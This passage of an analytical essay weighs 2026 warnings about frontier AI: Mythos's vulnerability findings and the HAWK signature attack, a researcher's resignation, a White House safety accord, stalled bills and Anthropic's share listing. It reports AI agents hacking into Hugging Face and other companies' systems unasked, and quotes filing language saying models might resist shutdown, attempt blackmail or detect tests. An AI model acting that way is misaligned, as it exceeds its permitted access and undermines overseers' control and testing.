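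The last row covers flaws of every severity, for which the Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 reports to 281 open-source projects and only 97 confirmed repairs. The other reports weren't necessarily false, since the customary period for repairs is 90 days, many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. But Anthropic had justified the project as a head start for defenders, and finding a flaw doesn't protect them until someone repairs it. The company admitted that it was adding work for people who already had too much.

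Mythos had its least impressive result on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's maintainers had already searched their code with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

Higher spending also makes the larger totals harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI points out that the partners were suddenly spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million of free use, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws, compared with its usual five to ten a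 month, but used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them.

### The attack on HAWK

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. Digital signatures are a mathematical method of proving that a message or a website is authentic. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but nobody had put it into use. Mythos worked with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics that made the scheme much easier to break. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

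The expected work of recovering the secret for HAWK's smallest key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports a running time of three hours and 42 minutes on one large server. Larger keys are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but remove the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The designers withdrew it from the competition the next day.

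Anyone with suitable hardware can run Anthropic's code and see whether it recovers a key. On the same day, the company announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Nobody can run this attack because it would need an impossible amount of data. Mythos devised it in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

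HAWK's designers had a strong reason to defend their work, so their agreement that the attack succeeds is strong evidence. But in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), co-designer Léo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daan van Gent, who had been working on an attack himself, thought only one modest step had been missing. Ducas considers that last step easier than finding the right direction.

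The HAWK attack is relevant to the most important part of Anthropic's April warning, that attacks which once needed rare expertise would soon need much less. A researcher from outside the field had defeated a serious candidate for a national standard in a few days. The result is not direct evidence for the warning, because a weakness in a mathematical design is different from a mistake in a program. At $100,000, the method is too expensive for most petty criminals, but not for an intelligence agency.

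### How far GPT-2 is a precedent

People who cite GPT-2 to cast doubt on the warnings about Mythos are judging the speakers by their record. Amodei and Clark had helped raise an earlier alarm that came to little, so it was sensible to give their word less weight in April, before outsiders had published much. That argument lost most of its force when other people began to supply evidence. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws for reasons unrelated to selling Anthropic shares, and Ducas gained nothing from the defeat of his own design. OpenAI had no comparable evidence in 2019. Its partners proved that GPT-2 could write propaganda, but nobody found the spammers and propagandists OpenAI had worried about.

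The GPT-2 precedent is more useful against the narrower claim that keeping Mythos from the public was necessary. Other groups copied GPT-2 within months, and OpenAI came close to Mythos within weeks, so Anthropic's restraint could not keep such abilities scarce for long. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in early May that GPT-5.5, already on sale to the public, was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that by late June an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber was slightly ahead of Mythos 5, the next version, on a test of reproducing known flaws. A US government order was restricting access to Mythos 5 at the time. Epoch AI thinks models have nearly reached the maximum score on that test, so the small difference means little.

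Sceptics add that no cyber catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. This is evidence that a company can sell a strong model with safeguards, but it does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos without them. The public version of GPT-5.5 blocks many of the requests an attacker would make, and it was clearly worse than Mythos at writing exploits on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic said in May that no company had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos.

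On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without protections. The six-month mark fell in December 2026. An open-weight model with the same abilities would be the hardest test of the warning, because nobody could withdraw it after release.

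## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the response in Washington

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Unlike the companies that withheld GPT-2 and Mythos, he had no model to sell. Three weeks later six technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, and on the same day a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have set compulsory standards.

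### Three weeks in September

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic knowledge from enormous amounts of data. He had done this for three years, nearly all at OpenAI, and reports of his time at Anthropic range from two to four months. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate but did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who saw the hazards carried on anyway, expecting a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

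Coxon also answered the suspicion that such warnings help sell AI. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He added that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He wanted rival laboratories to agree on a slower pace and thought a temporary ban on some advances might be necessary.

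Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend), agreed with him that evening. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), he also said that current models posed relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior people at AI companies tended to be more worried.

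Employees who say publicly that their company has no plan for its most dangerous product create bad publicity for it, especially shortly before a share sale. The posts are therefore good evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe. They are much weaker evidence for the 10 per cent figure, which was Hubinger's personal estimate.

Politicians from both parties responded on Wednesday 9 September. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning". Senator Bernie Sanders cited a poll in favour of banning superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said Congress should "get off the sidelines". On Friday Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he too had left to hold AI companies accountable.

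Dario Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September calling on the industry to slow down. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) sets out his three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, including desks, badges and laptops.
2. The US government would, if necessary, waive competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards.
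3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. Anderson Morris makes clear in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Amodei was not asking for a pause in training. Sam Altman agreed with him the same day and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

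Republican leaders were less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on Sunday that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate. On Monday Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, told the companies to "go ahead" and regulate themselves. He also told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

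### Whether the companies needed permission

Sacks was right about the first of Amodei's steps, which Anthropic took without asking anyone. The second is harder to do alone, as an invented example shows. Two companies share a market worth $40 billion a year. Each can spend $10 billion a year racing to build the next model, or $4 billion a year on a slower, more careful programme. If only one races, it takes three-quarters of the market.

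| Choice | First company's yearly profit | Second company's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Only the first slows down | $6 billion | $20 billion |
| Both slow down | $16 billion | $16 billion |

Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Coxon described this trap, which can catch people who sincerely fear what they are building. But both companies would earn $6 billion more if they slowed down together, even if AI were perfectly safe. Their customers would pay the same and wait longer for better products, which is why competition law restricts such agreements.

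An executive's support for a joint slowdown is therefore weak evidence of whether the executive is frightened. Slowing down alone would be stronger evidence, because it would cost $4 billion. Admitting outside evaluators costs far less, though a company with something to hide would still find it uncomfortable.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, raised the question of motive in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he did not want its chief executive to set the pace for everyone. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. The 2023 pause letter would have done the opposite, holding OpenAI back while others caught up. Altman and Musk still supported Amodei in September 2026, when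 they were no longer ahead, so protecting a lead can't be the whole explanation. Saving money might be part of it, since the benefit in the example doesn't depend on being first.

Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future thought the executives' warnings deserved attention but that Congress should not let the executives write the rules. She preferred independent experts and the communities most affected, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Her position is consistent with the economics, because a law could slow all the companies down without them negotiating the terms among themselves.

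### The accord of 29 September

Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September and afterwards signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among those who attended without signing.

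ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the text at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal checks on what its models can do, for instance in cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and on whether they break into systems without being told to;
- an internal team to make sure that those checks work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
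- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* reports that the companies choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings, and face no stated penalty for breaking their commitments. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may improve its models, which was the point of Amodei's essay. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

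California legislators removed compulsory outside audits from SB 53 in 2025 after industry opposition. A year later, several of the largest companies accepted outside audits on terms they controlled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This was a good result for the companies, which had asked for help in slowing down together and received public credit for promising to be careful, with no new legal duties.

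On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. Trump adopted the industry's grandest term while telling people not to be so negative, whereas critics of existential-risk framing often argue that grand claims about AI and fear of it reinforce each other.

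### The claim that a network arranged the publicity

Sacks argued on his podcast, *All-In*, that an existing network of campaigners had spread Coxon's message. Alexander Muse, a political commentator who agrees with him, makes the case in detail in the newsletter Amuse on X. Coxon posted his thread from an account with almost no history at 8.04 p.m. Washington time, 18 minutes after *The Wall Street Journal* posted its exclusive story about him. Within 15 minutes, three professional advocates had shared the thread with comments: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Someone who works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving followed about 12 minutes later. The thread had more than 123 million views within a day.

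Muse also reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project over two years. He also counts $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy *Network*, and Muse does not explain how the two are connected. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, so on Muse's account Tallinn part-owned the company and helped to pay some of the people who spread the warning about it.

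The timing shows that Coxon planned his announcement. The *Journal* had interviewed him, so he or someone helping him must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand. This is normal when an employee resigns in protest and wants people to notice.

It shows much less about the advocates. Muse finds it suspicious that three of them were watching an almost unused account on a Tuesday evening. But the *Journal* had published first, so anyone who follows AI news for a living had 18 minutes to read about Coxon and look him up. Their speed would be significant if they usually took hours to comment on such news, but Muse does not compare that evening with any other. Someone may have tipped them off, but a tip from Coxon or a friend would be ordinary campaigning and would not mean that Anthropic or a donor had staged the resignation.

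If Muse's figures are right, the same fund gave grants to both Encode AI and the AI Futures Project, so Calvin and Kokotajlo should not count as fully independent witnesses. Muse shows no such link for Wildeford's organisation or for Coefficient Giving. Tallinn's financial interest is harder to interpret than Muse suggests. Some of those who welcomed Coxon's warning wanted a ban on superintelligence, which would presumably have reduced the value of any stake Tallinn still held in Anthropic.

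Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. The evidence was a fellowship at Newspeak House, a political-technology network, and a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a programme of Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Coxon told the television presenter Bret Baier that he had worked with no one. He also cancelled an appearance on *All-In*, where Sacks had been ready to question him. Muse concedes that the fellowship and scholarship fit either account, and that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Messages between Coxon, the reporter and the advocates could settle the question, but nobody has produced any. On the public evidence, sympathetic and well-funded people amplified a planned resignation, and the allegation that Coxon was a plant is a guess.

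### Whose word the press took

The science writer Philip Ball focused more on why journalists believed the warning than on who had spread it. In Prospect he called it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic by repeating what Nick Bostrom and others had said for years. He thought reporters had assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* said only "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

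Emily Bender, one of the critics of the 2023 pause letter, gave a similar account in the essay. She criticised "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with insiders treated as authorities and critics either ignored or confined to a "sceptics box". Her complaint applies more strongly to what Coxon said about extinction than to what he said about his colleagues. He was well placed to report what they believed and how competition affected them. But any estimate of the chance of extinction depends on how armies, regulators or power companies would respond to a dangerous system, and people don't learn that by training language models. Bender wants many kinds of expertise, and these should include knowledge of what the newest models can do.

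Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, made the distraction argument in *Prospect*. If governments build rules around a "future fantasy", he wrote, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". In Washington, though, Johnson and Trump refused to regulate frontier models because they wanted the industry to look after itself, not because they wanted to concentrate on discrimination or surveillance.

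The journalist Karl Bode gave a better account of that refusal in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026). He argues that the real scandal is that America's public-interest regulators no longer function, and he complains that coverage of the panic hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. An accord without a regulator fits his argument well. He is less fair to Coxon, who he says predicted that software would gain human-level awareness. Coxon had written about systems that could hack anything and acquire money and power, which they might do without any awareness.

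The most elaborate criticism came in November, when Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, described the alarm as a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for public outrage far greater than the harm behind it. In the usual pattern, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, respectable people condemn some marginal group, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI has inverted this pattern, because the makers of the product spread the fear themselves and its target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of what they sell.

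They blame part of the confusion on the word "AI", which can mean a chatbot, a hiring program, a data centre or a superintelligence that nobody has built. Someone protesting against a data centre may end up repeating the companies' story about a single, unstoppable force. Fear of that force turns disputes over electricity, wages and copyright into technical problems for the companies' engineers to solve.

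The point about vocabulary is sound, and the White House illustrated it by deciding to rename a technology first and define it later. The diagnosis of panic has the same weakness as the charge of criti-hype. Showing that fear exceeds the danger requires an estimate of the danger, and Luccioni and LaCroix offer no estimate and no data on the executives' motives. The events of September also don't fit their inverted pattern very well, because a junior employee started the alarm by accusing his own company, while some of the most powerful people in American politics and business told the public to calm down.

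### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics could call the extinction warnings of 2023 pure speculation with little evidence against them, but by September 2026 they had some incidents to explain. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had on their own hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In the same month, Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed a further case in early September, describing the agent involved as "misaligned" but saying that its actions had stayed "within a narrow scope". It then searched hundreds of millions of records of its models' activity and said it had found nothing else as serious.

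Amodei said he wanted to slow down mainly because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. According to the Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he described the incident as a swarm of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Luccioni and LaCroix describe it more mildly, as agents going online to examine data on Hugging Face. They object that OpenAI's security failure came to look like a strange quirk of the software, when ordinary rules on corporate responsibility and product safety should have applied.

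They are right about responsibility. People at OpenAI decided what the agents could reach and how closely to watch them, so the company is to blame even if the agents acted on their own. But that responsibility is also a reason to take the incident seriously. If a leading developer cannot keep its agents out of another company's computers, then loss of control is a present harm with an identifiable victim as well as a forecast.

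The break-ins support the first step of the argument, that capable agents sometimes do harmful things nobody requested. They do not come close to showing that AI could kill everyone. For that, a system would need much greater abilities, and it would have to evade every attempt to shut it down and do physical damage on an enormous scale. Whether those later steps could happen remains a matter of judgement.

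Amodei's more specific forecast will be easier to judge. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period runs from March to September 2027. Coxon told the *Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Both warnings have dates, which Belsunces Gonçalves had said "deep hype" never has.

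### What Congress did

Senators had several bills to choose from by the end of September.

| Sponsors | Main provisions | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until federal rules exist | Announced on 3 September; no vote scheduled |
| John Kennedy | A shutdown mechanism in AI systems, controlled by the companies | Kennedy planned to seek the Senate's consent on 16 September |
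| Josh Hawley, with support from both parties | Rules on national security, civil liberties and labour | Introduced by mid-September; no vote scheduled |
| Mark Warner and Brian Schatz | A federal safety board with enforceable standards | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Rules on catastrophic risks | Still in preparation |

Representative Ted Lieu was also promoting what he called the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) found that members of both parties expected no legislation to advance. Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

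Warner's own bill came closest to a decision. It would have required frontier developers to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report an incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. While the executives were visiting the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected because the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. Cruz also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Three weeks earlier, he had said on television that AI was a catastrophic risk.

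Warner's speech contains the month's best evidence for the distraction hypothesis. He said he had pared the bill down as far as possible, and that if Congress did not get safety right, it might miss its chance to deal with jobs and liability. He was openly putting catastrophe ahead of present harms. Hawley's bill combined the two, however, and no vote was due on it either. It is also hard to blame Coxon for Congress's inaction, because a bipartisan bill to protect children online had stalled repeatedly before he became known.

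### What was already moving

Much of what followed Coxon's resignation had already begun. In July, Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's chief AI scientist had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. They wrote that society might need the option of buying time, and that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Sanders had announced his ban five days before Coxon resigned. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI the week Coxon resigned, but it concerned the break-in. Coxon himself said the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible, in a part of his thread that Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* published in Croatian.

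The resignation probably affected the timing of the debate more than its direction. It turned a discussion among executives and a few legislators into front-page news. Amodei's essay appeared four days later, though he might have published it that month anyway. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was a direct response to the essay, so Coxon may deserve a small share of the credit for that too.

The bills fared no better as the elections approached. The House planned to leave at the end of that week in mid-September and return in early November. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought Congress could not pass an AI law before the vote, and probably could not do so in the old Congress's final session in the weeks after it.

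In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) was still outlining what a federal law might contain. He wanted risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of the whole field. He again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then outside evaluators had started work inside Anthropic. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

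## What warnings earned and cost Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, investors paid $81 billion for shares in Anthropic in the largest stock-market listing on record. Jacob Coxon, who had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, had resigned ten weeks earlier. Some critics think that predicting catastrophe makes an AI company more valuable, and Anthropic is the developer they most often accuse of doing this. Its share price looks like a way to test their claim, but its warnings may also have contributed to the government order, Pentagon blacklisting and lawsuit it faced in 2026.

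### How fear might raise a share price

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, made a version of the argument in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong* (2024). He asks readers to suppose that someone will invent superintelligent AI in 2040, and then to consider the systems of 2039, which would be almost as capable but still under the control of a company or a government. Their owner could use them to destroy democracy on purpose, or could damage it unintentionally, for instance by enriching shareholders until inequality became too great. The owners of AI would therefore be dangerous before AI was, and research on giving AI the right values would not help. Acemoglu wants stronger institutions to restrain the companies.

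He thinks people worry about superintelligence instead partly because of hype. The more they hear about it, the sooner they expect it, and investors fund whatever seems likely to produce it. In the article, which the Oman Observer also printed, he wrote that technology executives "will get another free pass".

Acemoglu offered no evidence that investors behave this way. His argument also applies to any talk of superintelligence, hopeful or fearful. An executive who promises that AI will cure cancer tells investors that the technology is powerful without alarming legislators, so a critic needs to show what warnings of danger add to that message.

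In June 2026 Acemoglu told Fortune that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Investors who are counting on such gains have to believe that this kind of AI is coming, and a company that keeps talking about it helps them believe. Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by only about 0.55 per cent over ten years. He called about 80 per cent of the discussion of AI "brainless", by which he meant speculative, and wanted more of it to be about corporate power.

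In August, Acemoglu complained that people escalate every argument about AI because that gets attention, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026). But he also said that anyone who still thought AI merely parroted text had their head in the sand.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, applied a similar idea to Coxon and Amodei in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks such warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends it. Like Andrew Ng, he thinks companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations benefit if their product sounds powerful enough to end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

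Serazio also studied more than 70 television advertisements for AI, and they fit his argument badly. Their themes included efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, and some showed AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, some companies would presumably have used it in their advertisements. Investors might still respond differently, since they are buying a share of what AI could earn later.

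### The share sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The first day's closing price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including shares it had promised but not yet issued.

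| Date in 2026 | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| 19 November | $97.17 | First day's close, after opening at $111.50 |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price during trading |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close after a rise of 15.9 per cent in one day |
| 4 December | $126.00 | Record close |

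Analysts and reporters gave many reasons for the fall, but none involved extinction. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* blamed doubts about the return on AI spending, a brief leadership crisis at Nvidia, and share sales by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Each sold more than $280 million of stock the day after the debut. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* added that Anthropic had issued a great many shares, a large portion of them to existing backers. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) attributed the December record to third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, compared with a reported $10 billion at OpenAI. Explanations of daily price movements are often guesses, but these at least show what people in the market were talking about.

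The sale left each of the seven co-founders with shares worth more than $20 billion. They have pledged to give 80 per cent of their stock to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Google and Amazon, which had invested early, got back several times what they put in.

### What Anthropic told investors

American law requires a company selling shares to the public to list the risks that could cost investors money, and shareholders can sue if it leaves out an important one, so lawyers tend to include everything they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's was still unusually long, taking up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for the earlier list from SpaceX, which also develops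 AI.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It wrote that models might resist being shut down, try blackmail, or detect that they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. It also warned that an accident with any company's frontier model could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, harming Anthropic's business regardless of its own conduct.

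The State of AI, a website, had predicted that lawyers would rewrite extinction as a risk that fits securities law, because securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial. The prediction was roughly right. After many of its warnings about runaway systems, Anthropic added that they "could adversely affect our business". It could hardly have left the subject out, because Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment research, had just said in public that AI might kill everyone.

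Because a company may have to disclose a danger even when it expects to lose by doing so, the risk pages are poor evidence that Anthropic sells through fear. The wording is better evidence, because Anthropic could choose how much to emphasize each risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction seriously, found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Amodei also tried to calm fears about AI on the morning of the listing, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*.

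The timing of Anthropic's decision to tone down its talk of extinction is odd if it believed that such talk attracted investors. It might have thought that everyone had already heard the message, but a simpler explanation is that it didn't want to frighten buyers.

The founders' letter in the same filing is closer to advertising. They wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic largely to secure the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* described the combination of enormous risk and potential as in some ways the company's main selling point. That supports a milder version of Serazio's claim, that Anthropic presents itself as the careful maker of a dangerous product. But Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety work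 were unclear, as Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.

### Separating the warnings from everything else

Revenue accounts for most of the rise in Anthropic's value during 2026. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). By the end of October the yearly rate was $81 billion, according to CNA's *Was Anthropic’s record US$81 billion listing a vote of confidence in AI?*. Investors valued the company at about 20.5 times yearly revenue in May and about 21.6 times at the end of its first day of trading. The ratio barely changed over a period that included Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

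The warnings may still have had an effect. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and investors had become nervous about AI companies in general. Both should have lowered the ratio, so something may have held it up. It could have been fear, or it could have been the quality of Anthropic's models, which The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) described as the most capable. These explanations are hard to separate because the same abilities can make a model frightening and valuable, as Mythos's skill with code did.

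Economists use a method called an event study to isolate the effect of one piece of news. They measure how a share normally moves with the market, then calculate how far it departed from that pattern on the day of the news:

*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

The numbers *a* and *b* are estimated from the share's behaviour over the preceding months. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, so the share usually falls 1.5 per cent when the market falls 1 per cent. If the market falls 1 per cent on the day of a warning and the share rises 2 per cent, the abnormal return is 3.5 per cent. But if the share's abnormal returns ordinarily have a standard deviation of 3 per cent, one at least that large, in either direction, will occur on about one day in four. To detect an average effect of 1 per cent, a researcher would need at least 36 separate warnings.

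Anthropic's shares had traded for only 11 days by 4 December, too few to show how they normally trade, and the company was still private when it issued its best-known warnings. Prediction markets offer a partial substitute for share prices. Two days before Coxon resigned, bettors on Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60 per cent chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Mowshowitz used prediction markets to estimate that disappointing revenue figures later took about 4 per cent off the company's expected value. A researcher could do the same for the days around Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay.

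Cruder signs also suggest that expectations changed little. According to Edelsten's *What retail investors need to know before jumping into Anthropic's IPO*, some investors already expected a valuation of $2 trillion in August. Late in September, after the warnings, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* still put it at about $2 trillion. Such round numbers could hide a change of several per cent in either direction.

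Even a clear jump after a warning could have several explanations. A good study would compare Anthropic with other AI developers and with Nvidia, which sells them chips.

| What investors conclude from a warning | Anthropic | Other developers | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is more powerful than they thought | Up | Up | Up |
| Anthropic is more trustworthy than its rivals | Up | Level or down | Level |
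| Strict rules are more likely | Down | Down | Down |
| Developers may agree to slow down and save money | Up | Up | Down |

Acemoglu and Serazio predict the result in the first row. Amodei's September essay could have produced any of the four results, because it described AI as powerful, presented his company as responsible, and asked for both a law and a joint slowdown.

### Recruits and customers

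Warnings could benefit Anthropic without directly affecting its share price. Acemoglu thought that hype attracts talented people as well as money, and such people are especially valuable to a small company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and yearly revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee.

Fortune reported in December that Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. The tactic pressures rivals only if recruits give reasons the rivals would rather not hear, and safety is an obvious one. But people also join Anthropic for money. The listing made many of its employees millionaires, so nobody can tell from its recruiting success how much its warnings helped.

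A reputation for caution is also easy to lose. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, discusses a call for staff and applicants to reconsider working at Anthropic, and accusations that the company quietly weakened its safety commitments. In the week of the share sale, some safety campaigners published an open letter accusing the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Coxon joined a protest outside its headquarters on the day trading began. People who choose an employer because it takes extinction seriously may be the most likely to denounce it if they think it no longer does.

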